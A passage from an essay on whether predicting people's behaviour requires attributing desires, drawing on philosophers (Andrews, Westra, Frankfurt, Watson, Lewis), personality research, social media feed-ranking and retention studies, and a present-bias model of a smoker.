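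A single choice of a different kind would be more informative than all forty. Suppose the patient has to choose between a heart surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who is always in a hurry. If people act on their preferences nine times out of ten, a patient who wants explanations is nine times as likely to choose the surgeon as one who wants a family doctor.

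## A waiter and an honest colleague: predicting from roles, habits and character

A customer in a café expects the waiter to bring a menu because waiters do that, and Marta's colleagues expect her to take the same train home as yesterday because she always takes it. The customer and the colleagues don't seem to have worked out what the waiter or Marta wants. If most everyday predictions are like this, Dennett was wrong to think that people ordinarily predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires.

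Philosophers who raise this objection call their view pluralism, because they think people predict one another by many methods. Kristin Andrews argues in *It's in your nature* (2008) that attributing desires is only one of these methods, and she extends the argument in her book *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012).

### Scripts and roles

When Andrews asks a bank teller for $100 from her account, she expects to get it for the same reasons she expects it from a cash machine. Both have always paid out before, and both are there to pay out. This is close to what Dennett calls the design stance, since a person with a job also has a function.

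Other predictions are based on a rule of thumb or on someone's past behaviour. When a student tells Andrews that he will come at 3 p.m. for a make-up exam, she expects him because people generally do what they say they will. If she is cooking steak for a guest with traditional tastes, she expects the guest to bring red wine. She makes the same prediction whether the guest thinks etiquette demands it, likes what tannin does for beef, or hopes to impress her with an expensive label.

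Andrews also argues that knowing what people want can be less useful than it seems. A philosophy textbook predicts that Mary will miss a faculty meeting because she believes Fred will be there and can't stand him. Andrews wouldn't rely on this prediction if a vote depended on it. Mary may want to do her job well, or she may be on her best behaviour before a tenure review. Andrews would rather know whether Mary *said* she was staying away. That seems sensible, but most of what Andrews finds missing from the textbook's explanation is other desires, so the example shows that one desire is often not enough to predict what someone will do.

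José Luis Bermúdez, in *The Domain of Folk Psychology*, questions a similar consensus. (Folk psychology is philosophers' name for our everyday understanding of other people.) He relies partly on *scripts*, which are people's knowledge of what usually happens, and who does what, in a familiar kind of situation. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s for work on artificial intelligence, with a restaurant as their main example. According to Eickers's *Scripts and Social Cognition* (2023), Bermúdez thinks that people following a script attribute no mental states to one another, but that scripts cover only highly structured, recurring situations. Eickers gives the example of asking someone for the bread they are holding. A stranger in the street will probably refuse and a baker will hand it over, and we can predict both without a theory of what either wants.

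Bermúdez also discusses tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying what the other player did last. To follow it, a player has to know what the other player did but not why. This is weaker support for pluralism about prediction, because tit-for-tat is a rule for how to act, which someone can follow without predicting anything.

### Why the waiter brings the menu

Roles and routines predict behavior only because people have reasons to keep to them. The waiter wants his wages and tips, and if the owner stops paying him, he may stop bringing menus. Those reasons explain why the customer's forecast is right, but the customer didn't use them to make it. The chess program Maia's predictions also depended on players wanting to win, though the program didn't include that as an assumption.

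The philosopher Alvin Goldman replies that we first learn to predict people by imagining ourselves with their beliefs and desires. After many similar cases, we form a generalisation and use it as a shortcut. On this view, scripts depend on an earlier ability to attribute desires.

Andrews answers that small children make such forecasts too early for this to be right. A girl whose father says "I'm going to chase you!" expects him to chase her, though she may be too young to pass the *false-belief task*, which tests whether a child expects people to look for an object where they wrongly believe it is. By age three, children also have scripts for events such as birthday parties.

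This evidence is about *beliefs*, though. Andrews herself reports that children talk about desires by age two and understand desire much earlier than belief. The girl may expect a chase because she thinks her father wants one. So the evidence from children does little to show that anyone predicts people without attributing desires to them.

Pluralists have better evidence that thinking about what people want can lead to wrong predictions. In an experiment that Andrews describes, Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave some people a lottery ticket and let others pick one of three. They then asked each person what price they would accept to sell it back. Those who had no choice asked for $1.60 on average, and those who had picked their own asked for $6.29. Observers who watched a video of one version or the other predicted $3.47 for the people given a ticket and $4.62 for those who chose, a difference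 that was not statistically significant. The observers presumably knew that people like money, but they couldn't work out from that how much choosing a ticket raises its price, which they could have learned from a record of earlier sales.

In another study, Timothy Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur asked students to predict whether they would be friendly towards a fellow student. Those who first thought about their reasons were more confident in their predictions but less accurate. Andrews suggests that people settle on the first plausible reason they think of and then look for support for it. These students were predicting their own behaviour, so the result may not carry over to predicting others.

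### A waiter who sits down

Suppose Marta orders a coffee. The waiter brings it and sits down opposite her. She can't use the restaurant script to predict what he will do next.

She can think of three explanations. If he feels faint and wants to rest, he will stay until it passes and be glad of some water. If he recognises her from the school and wants to talk, he will soon mention it. If he wants to avoid the man who has just walked in, he will keep his back to the door and get up once the man has gone.

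The waiter turns his chair away from the door and asks Marta to pretend they are having a conversation. She can now predict that he will stay where he is as long as the man is at the counter. If the man starts towards their table, she can expect the waiter to slip into the kitchen, although she has never seen a waiter do that. She bases both predictions on his momentary want to avoid the man, and doesn't need to know whether he owes the man money or used to go out with the man's sister. She still expects somebody to bring her the bill, because the rest of the restaurant script still applies.

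Andrews accepts that such cases call for beliefs and desires. In her own, milder example, the food doesn't come and the customers wonder whether the waiter is too busy or has forgotten the order. She thinks we mainly need to attribute desires when someone behaves in a way we have no precedent for. We then have to explain what the person has done before we can predict what they will do next.

Eickers thinks scripts can cover more than Bermúdez allows, because people can combine them. If we combine a script for buying bread with one for anger, we expect an angry customer to complain about the wait and the assistant to apologise or get angry too. A script for feeling faint could also cover Marta's first explanation, but to choose that script, she would have to decide that the waiter felt faint and wasn't hiding. Using scripts in this way takes much the same reasoning as attributing desires.

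### Stale popcorn

Habits are more personal than roles. In a 2002 study by Wendy Wood and colleagues, people noted every hour what they were doing. About 43% of the actions they recorded were things they did almost every day and usually in the same place. Someone with a good record of a person's week could presumably predict much of what that person does without asking what any of it is for.

A habit can even outlast the desire it once served. In 2011 David Neal, Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less when it was stale. Those with a strong habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like it. Someone could have predicted this correctly from what they usually did at the cinema, but not from what they enjoyed.

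The habit had less effect in unfamiliar conditions. When people watched videos in a meeting room, or had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use, even those with a strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn. How much they ate now depended partly on what they liked, so a predictor had to know their preferences.

Likewise, Marta's colleagues can predict which train she will usually take without knowing that she has a son, but they can't predict what she will do on a day when the trains aren't running.

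### Tom and the dropped wallet

Character traits are supposed to help us predict people where we have no habit to go by. We expect an honest colleague to be honest even about things we have never seen him deal with. Westra, in *Character and theory of mind*, argues that pluralists can't explain these predictions. On their account, we learn to associate a trait with certain behaviour in certain situations, such as generosity with large tips in restaurants. If we take "restaurants" broadly, we will expect a generous woman to leave a large tip even after terrible service, or when a friend is paying. If we take it narrowly, we won't apply what we have seen in a well-lit sushi restaurant to a dim one. Westra's solution is that the differences that matter are the ones the person believes are relevant to their goals.

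He proposes that observers organise their expectations in a hierarchy, from what lasts longest to what changes fastest. Traits are at the top, because observers expect them to last for much of a lifetime. Below them are beliefs and goals, and at the bottom are the movements that carry out the goals. A trait makes some goals more probable than others, and a goal does the same for movements. If someone does something surprising, the observer can revise the lower levels, the trait, or neither.

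In Westra's example, a woman drops her wallet in front of Tom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest Tom has a 90% chance of wanting to return it, and a dishonest Tom only 30%. Otherwise he wants to keep it. If he wants to return it, he has an 80% chance of calling out to her. If he wants to keep it, the chance is 5%, in case somebody is watching. The probability that he calls out is then:

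- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 73% if he is honest
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 28% if he is dishonest

The observer can also infer Tom's character from his behaviour. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 80% sure that Tom was honest should be only about 60% sure after seeing him stay silent.

Now suppose the woman's bus has already pulled away. Calling out is pointless, so we expect an honest Tom to pocket the wallet and take it to the police. A dishonest Tom will pocket it too. An observer who simply associates honesty with calling out would get the honest Tom wrong, while one who thinks about goals can predict that both Toms will pocket the wallet now and do different things with it later.

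Westra cites evidence that people's judgements of traits and mental states affect each other. Observers are less likely to attribute an action to character when they suspect an ulterior motive. People also judge a stranger's trustworthiness from the face within about a tenth of a second, which makes sense if traits guide the expectations that follow. But this evidence doesn't show that every prediction from a trait involves attributing a desire. Andrews predicts that a self-centred woman won't hold the lift for her. The woman may fail to notice that someone is coming, without wanting to leave anyone behind.

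### What "honest" ascribes

Andrews thinks that a trait can stand for a class of behaviour, without referring to what the person wants. She points out that autistic children who can't attribute beliefs have learned from therapists to connect a smile with the word "happy", and "happy" with laughing and hugging. Westra objects that this lesson is about emotions rather than traits. He agrees with her that a trait differs from a desire, because returning a wallet satisfies the desire to return it, while an honest person is still honest afterwards. That distinguishes honesty from a momentary desire, but a standing desire not to cheat anyone would also remain after the wallet was returned.

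Suppose a colleague has handled the petty cash for ten years and has never taken any. He may be afraid of the auditors. He may hate the thought of taking what isn't his, without ever having asked himself why. Or he may have thought about it and decided that he values honesty more than money. In ordinary circumstances, we would expect him to leave the cash alone whichever explanation is true, so for this prediction "honest" can simply mean that he won't take it.

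If the auditors stop coming, the forecasts differ. Fear no longer keeps him from taking the money, so anyone who still expects to find it there is relying on something more lasting. A standing desire would be enough to support that prediction. His reflective values would matter if, for example, someone offered him a clever argument that the school owed him the money. Even then, a predictor who relied on those values might be wrong, because people don't always live up to them. Andrews describes a woman who sincerely believes in racial equality and attends rallies for it, but who discriminates without realising. Her behaviour is easier to predict from a trait she would deny having than from the value she holds.

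### One act or many

Traits help predict behaviour only if people behave consistently enough. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and found that measures of personality rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. At a correlation of 0.30, someone in the top half for a trait has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance alone. Mischel cited a 1920s study of honesty in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with typical correlations of around 0.2.

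Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one act measures character as poorly as one question measures someone's knowledge of history. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days were very stable.

The arithmetic explains why. If any two acts correlate at *r*, the average of *n* acts correlates with the average of *n* others at *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.2, the results are:

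| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right. From fifty observations, we can closely predict how honest a child will be over the next fifty occasions, but a good deal of doubt remains about the next one. The values in the last column can't rise above the square root of 0.2, about 0.45, however long the record is.

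Later work is consistent with this. William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) combined 15 studies in which people reported several times a day how they were behaving. People's scores on personality questionnaires correlated with their average behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56. The true correlations may be lower, because the same people filled in the questionnaires and reported their own behaviour.

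Famous effects of situations are similar in size to those of traits, although some psychologists and philosophers concluded from results like Mischel's that situations, and not traits, determine what people do. In one well-known experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk, and their route passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted this and other famous effects of situations into correlations and got about 0.4.

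The experiment is also poor evidence against attributing desires. Being late presumably affected the students because they wanted to be on time. Someone who knew about this momentary desire would have predicted their behavior better than someone who knew only that they were devout.

Westra points out that his hierarchy describes how observers think, so it could be correct even if nobody had stable traits. Similarly, it is true that many educated adults expect a ball whirled on a string to keep curving after it is released, although it doesn't. Westra accepts that judgements of character must have at least some predictive value, or people wouldn't rely on them so much. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, whom Andrews follows, suggest that predicting from traits works because we usually see people in the same setting. A colleague who is patient in the office will probably be patient there tomorrow,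 but may be impatient on a long drive.

People seem to rely more on past behavior than on traits when they predict a specific behavior. In a 1974 study by Mischel and colleagues, participants had to predict how many hours Paul, a college runner, would train for his next meet. They could learn either how long he had trained the week before or how hard-working his best friend thought he was. Significantly more of them chose last week's hours.

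## A social media feed: predicting clicks from momentary wants

Social media companies rely on records of what people have done, much like the participants who predicted Paul's training from last week's hours. A program selects and orders the posts in each user's feed, mainly by forecasting what the user will do with each post in the next few seconds. Better forecasts keep people on the service for longer, so they see more advertisements.

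### How a feed ranks posts

In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the code behind its "For You" feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the code's main steps. The program gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A neural network makes about sixty forecasts for each post, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds the user will look at it. The program multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds up the results. After some adjustments, it shows the user the 35 highest-scoring posts.

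Suppose Marta opens the app at supper. The posts it could show her include a photo of a cake from a bakery she follows and a stranger's angry post about school funding. The weights below come from X's code, but the forecasts are invented.

| Forecast | Weight | Cake | Points | Angry post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
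| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.190 | | 0.458 |

X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which brings the angry post down to 0.344. The angry post still ranks above the cake post, even though Marta is four times as likely to like the cake post.

The weights reflect what X wants from its users, and the company can change them without changing any forecast. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by December.

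According to X's description of the code, the program looks up facts about a user including the topics the user follows, the accounts that follow each other, the user's IP address and the posts it has already served. The network also uses the person's recent interactions and numbers it has learned to associate with that person. Some of these facts reflect deliberate choices, such as which topics to follow, but many are just records of earlier visits.

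Like the chess program Maia, this is a black-box predictor. Someone trying to make the same predictions by attributing desires would need only momentary wants, such as an urge to correct a stranger. Whether Marta thinks supper is a good time to argue with strangers would matter much less, because she already has the phone in her hand when she sees the post.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

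If people always engaged with what they wanted to see, a feed that maximised engagement would also show them the posts they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. At the time, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement. According to CSMaP's *what can we learn from twitters open source algorithm*, in the weights Twitter published a few weeks later, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted retweets, and a predicted like counted half as much as a predicted retweet.

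The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that the program had chosen for each person, hiding them from view meanwhile. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They then showed the participant both sets in random order and asked, for each post, whether the participant wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

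Overall, people rated the program's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts, a very small difference. But they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political posts. The political posts it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

Yet the ranked feed kept people on the service. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that users whom Twitter had left on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed.

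The audit doesn't show that Twitter's forecasts were wrong. A program can correctly predict that someone will reply to a post they would rather not have seen. The audit also didn't measure reflective values directly. Participants answered questions about roughly twenty posts in a row, and some may have rejected angry posts because that seemed the respectable answer. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

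Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The preferences people state when asked can therefore be as partisan as their impulses to reply.

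### Longer visits, less satisfaction

People can keep scrolling when they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

The model divides the user into two parts. The impulsive part reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The considered part decides whether to continue only when the impulsive part has no interest. It also decides whether to visit the service at all, taking into account what the impulsive part will do.

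The model describes the posts and the user with four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the considered part, while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have got from spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the considered part still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive part.

The considered part gains from 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. The impulsive part then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, which are worth nothing to the considered part and cost *W* each. The net value of a visit is therefore:

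(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. The user then gains 1 point from each of about ten posts. The table shows what happens when the company makes its posts harder to resist without making them any better.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
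| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.9, visits become almost twice as long and lose nine-tenths of their value. At 0.92, a visit would last 21.5 posts and have a value of −1.5, so the user stays away. Someone tracking only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly stopped visiting.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company sets *p* to 0 and raises *q* to about 0.947, so that its posts stay interesting for longer, the user again views 19 posts, but the visit is now worth 19 points instead of 1. The company can't distinguish between the two cases by the average length of a visit. Posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the value of a visit increases until *p* is about 0.68, then starts to fall.

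The model shows why a predictor can be excellent over seconds and poor over months. When a visit lasts 19 posts on average, a program that always predicts "one more post" is right about 95% of the time. It would be just as accurate on the user's last day. Predicting that the user is about to quit requires knowing what the considered part of the user gets from a visit.

But the model probably overstates how much control the considered part has. It assumes that people open the app only when they correctly expect the visit to be worthwhile. If Marta also opens the app on impulse, she may keep using it for years even though it leaves her worse off, and anyone who relied on her considered judgement to predict that she would quit would be wrong.

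Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a service and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. In the example where *p* is 0.9, users would ask for ten posts and view nineteen.

### Predicting who will still be there next year

The companies care about *retention*, or whether people keep using the service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about predicting it. A typical problem is to predict from a week's data how a change to the ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

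Such forecasts mostly succeed, whereas they should often fail if momentary behaviour were a poor guide to the long term. The experts agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest method, which assumes that the later effect on a measure will be the same as the early effect. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision the company would have made after two weeks matched the one it would have made after two months 95% of the time.

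The exceptions include changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had exceeded that of the comparison group.

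The two-part model predicts these reversals. A clickbait headline gets clicks by provoking momentary curiosity, but it doesn't satisfy readers, and people who are let down often enough come back less. A predictor could foresee this by assuming that people want something worthwhile for their time, a standing desire they may never have reflected on. A company that has already run a two-year experiment could also predict the next result by analogy, without considering desires. In both cases the forecast is for an average over many users, which is easier to predict than whether Marta will leave.

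### Do stated preferences improve the forecast?

Many platforms ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, and train a program to predict how everyone else would answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that on one platform, these predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms nevertheless said that at least one such program's predictions correlated with long-term retention, though predictions based on other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

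Studies from 2025 and 2026 have separated casual actions from more deliberate ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for actions during a visit that predict whether people return. After the researchers accounted for how many posts each person had seen, clicks on posts predicted a lower chance of returning, although they had predicted a higher chance before the adjustment. Saving a post predicted a higher chance both before and after. People who save a recipe presumably expect to want it later, so a save is better evidence than a click of desires that will outlast the visit.

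Pinterest, a service for collecting images, used a similar idea in its ranking. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, that added a prediction of whether people would go back to what they had saved. Clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. This is a gain in one kind of return visit, and people can revisit more images without staying with the service any longer.

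*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closest to testing whether explicit judgements predict retention, although it studies Meta's AI chatbot, not a feed. People who gave more "love" reactions to the chatbot's answers were more likely to be active in their second week, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used it on the first day. Thumbs-down reactions predicted the opposite. But a "love" reaction given straight after an answer is also momentary, and two weeks is a short time to measure retention.

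A longer record of someone's tastes helps with only some forecasts. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) tested a summary of shoppers' long-term style in an online shop across 25 markets. The summary was useful when people were browsing, but when they typed a search, what they wanted at that moment mattered more. The test measured purchases and similar actions, not whether customers stayed.

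None of these studies asked people what they value and then tested whether the answers improved a forecast of who would leave. Such research needs to follow the same users for a long time, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published work that tracks people's experience of recommendations in this way.

### Which forecasts need deeper desires

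Predicting what someone will do further in the future doesn't always require attributing deeper desires to them. If Marta has a subscription that renews automatically, her past payments may be enough to predict that she will pay next year. But if the company doubles the price and asks her to confirm, a predictor may also need to know what she gets from the service.

Predicting whether she will quit the app is harder, because she might do it after one bad evening or after months of wishing she spent less time on her phone. Her clicks could look the same in both cases. If she has told a friend that she wants her evenings with her son back, the friend knows something her clicks don't show. But the friend may overestimate the chance that she will act on that wish, and a company with records of millions of people who deleted the app may predict better.

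Regret differs from clicking because it is a judgement rather than an action. Marta may spend an hour arguing about school funding and be glad she did, or she may wish she had read to her son instead. A program can learn to predict which she will report, but only if someone has asked people like her how they felt afterwards. Without that data, predicting her answer would require knowing how she thinks she should spend her evenings.

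## A smoker who wants to quit: does prediction need reflective values?

Someone who regrets an hour of arguing online may wish that the urge to argue had been weaker. That wish is a second-order desire, and philosophers have mostly studied such desires through drug addicts. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes three addicts who take the same drug and have the same physical dependence, but differ in their attitude to their craving and in nothing else.

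### Three addicts, one drug

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. He uses *will* to mean whichever first-order desire moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and it needn't include a wish to act on that desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave narcotics so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want to take any. Usually, though, people who want to have a desire also want it to move them to act. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

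The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but he always fails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it. The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He can plan cleverly to get the drug, and he may even have some desire to refrain. Frankfurt thinks all non-human animals and very young children are wantons.

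Frankfurt designed these cases to explain free will and moral responsibility. As Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes, the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but they differ in whether they express themselves in doing it. A predictor who has to forecast the next dose gains nothing from this difference. It becomes useful when something changes. Frankfurt's descriptions imply roughly the following:

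| Situation | Unwilling addict | Willing addict | Wanton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The craving is at full strength | Takes the drug | Takes the drug | Takes the drug |
| The craving starts to fade | Tries to keep it weak | Tries to revive it | Follows whichever desire is now stronger |
| A doctor offers a cure | Accepts | Refuses | Depends on which desire is stronger that day |

Most smokers are less helpless than Frankfurt's addicts, but their next cigarette is about as easy to predict. Suppose Marta's brother Adam smokes after supper. He has finished eating and his cigarettes are on the table. Marta can predict that he will light one without knowing what he thinks of smoking or whether he will enjoy it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites research showing that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, and that a treatment can suppress one without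 affecting the other.

Nobody could have predicted from Adam's craving for cigarettes that he would empty his ashtray, hide it in the garage and look up the times of a stop-smoking group.

### Watson and Lewis on valuing

Gary Watson's argument in *Free Agency* (1975) implies that Adam can want not to want cigarettes without valuing being a non-smoker. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why the person should side with it. Someone could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, and he would then be a wanton one level up.

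Frankfurt saw that people could go on forming desires about desires without end. He answered that a decisive commitment stops the series. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to have that want. Watson replies that either the stopping point is arbitrary or the commitment is what matters, not the levels of desire.

Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a good and defensible life. He thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they should act on. If Adam decides that he ought to stop smoking, he will then want his craving not to move him to smoke, and this second-order desire results from his value.

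Watson also describes feelings that are easily mistaken for values. A woman raised to think divorce is wicked may be reluctant to divorce, and feel guilty about it, even though she now sees no reason to stay married. A craving can also be part of something a person values. One of Watson's examples is the cigarette after a fine meal, which makes no sense to anyone who has never craved tobacco. Adam might value that cigarette and be sorry to lose his taste for it, but still want to give up the other nineteen.

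David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defended a view much closer to Frankfurt's. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His addict desires a high but wishes he didn't, and would like to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind. So the addict values sobriety, even while he has no desire for it. Lewis rejected the idea that valuing is a kind of judgement that something is good. His formula seems to need a restriction, because Frankfurt's doctor desires to desire a drug that he doesn't value at all. (Lewis also defined what *is* valuable, by what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. A forecast of what Adam will do this week has to rely on what he values now.)

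The dispute matters to a predictor when two people have the same second-order desire for different reasons. Suppose two of Adam's colleagues wish they didn't crave cigarettes. One is embarrassed by the smell on his clothes, and the other has decided that he doesn't want to depend on anything. If both move to an office where everybody smokes on the balcony, we would expect the embarrassed man to stop trying to quit. We can't predict this from the second-order desire alone, because both men have it. Lewis could distinguish them by excluding desires that people want to be rid of only for the sake of something else. But a predictor who applies that rule has to find out why each man wants to lose the craving, which is much the same question Watson would ask.

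### Giving the lighter to a neighbour

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), published five years after Frankfurt's paper, Dennett considered when we need to ascribe such attitudes. His rule is to ascribe the simplest, lowest-order beliefs and desires that account for the behaviour.

Dennett applies the rule to a dog who wanted the chair her master was sitting in. When whimpering failed, she went to the front door and scratched at it. He got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe, falsely, that she wanted to go out. But Dennett points out that she may just have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, which wouldn't require her to have any beliefs about his beliefs.

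The philosopher David Wilson notes that Dennett, to be consistent, must ascribe complicated attitudes on the same practical grounds as simple ones, and that he does. As with Nozick's Martians, Dennett grants that a predictor never strictly needs to ascribe attitudes of any order, so what matters is how much ascribing them helps.

By Dennett's rule, Adam's hiding the ashtray is weak evidence of reflective values, since he may just not want their mother to see it when she comes to lunch. But suppose that, at a moment when he has no craving, he gives his lighter and cigarettes to a neighbour and asks her not to return them, however much he pleads. To predict this, Marta has to assume that he expects to want a cigarette later and wants that desire not to lead him to smoke.

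Dennett thinks that acting on a second-order desire means using arguments, threats and bribes on oneself, as one would on another person. He excludes methods that bypass a person's reason, such as taking a pill. By that standard, a nicotine patch wouldn't count, but a promise to spend the cigarette money on a holiday would. An observer who knows that Adam is an unwilling smoker can expect him to try methods like that promise, which would be surprising from a willing smoker.

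Conflicts with an impulse don't always involve a value, though. Sotala describes a task in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats on the tray that the child *doesn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, even though they understand the rule. We could predict this from a record of earlier attempts alone. But to predict that the child would be pleased if an adult did the pointing, we have to know that the child wants more treats. That is an ordinary first-order desire, and Adam's struggle may also be between a craving and an ordinary desire.

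### Six now, ten later

Economists can describe Adam's struggle as *present bias*, without a hierarchy of desires. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard model, they add up the value of everything that will happen later, multiply it by a number between 0 and 1, usually written β, and add the value of what they get now.

Suppose satisfying a craving is worth 6 to Adam at the time, and each day without cigarettes brings health benefits worth 10 later. Let β be one half.

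| Decision | Smoking | Not smoking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, about today | 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | He smokes |
| Today, about tomorrow | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | He plans to stop |
| Tomorrow, about tomorrow | 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | He smokes again |

Adam can go on like this for years, sincerely planning every night to stop the next day. A *naive* smoker believes the plan each time, while a *sophisticated* one knows that tomorrow he will feel as he does today. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) points out that models of this type predict that sophisticated people will look for ways to restrict their own future choices. Standard economic models, in which people don't change their minds merely because the moment has come, don't predict this.

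Adam could restrict himself by handing over a deposit that he will lose if he smokes. The loss comes later, so tomorrow he will halve it too. If the deposit is *D*, smoking is then worth 6 − *D*/2, and not smoking is still worth 5. He will hold out if *D* is more than 2. A deposit of 4 reduces the value of smoking to 4, so it works. With a deposit of 1, smoking is worth 5.5, so he smokes and loses the money. A smoker who underestimates his future craving might well choose a deposit that is too small.

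A willing smoker, by contrast, has no reason to hand over any deposit. If giving up is worth only 4 to him, he prefers to smoke both today, by 6 to 2, and tomorrow, by 3 to 2.

With three numbers, the model can predict that Adam will smoke tonight, that he will intend to stop tomorrow, and that he may pay to be held to that intention. Signing such a contract involves a desire about a desire, because he wants tomorrow's craving not to make him smoke. He may want this only because he wants healthy lungs. It is still a second-order volition by Frankfurt's definition, which doesn't restrict people's reasons for having one. But it doesn't show that Adam has a reflective value in Watson's sense, because a standing desire for health is enough to lead him to sign, much as wanting more treats was enough in the child's case.

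The 10 may still depend on a reflective value. Suppose a new vaccine prevents every disease that smoking causes. If Adam wanted to stop because he was afraid of cancer, the benefit of stopping might fall from 10 to 2. He would then prefer tomorrow's cigarette by 3 to 1, and we would expect him to stop trying to quit. His colleague who doesn't want to depend on anything would keep his 10 and should still want to stop. The same three numbers described both men before the vaccine, so a predictor using only the model could not have known whose 10 would change.

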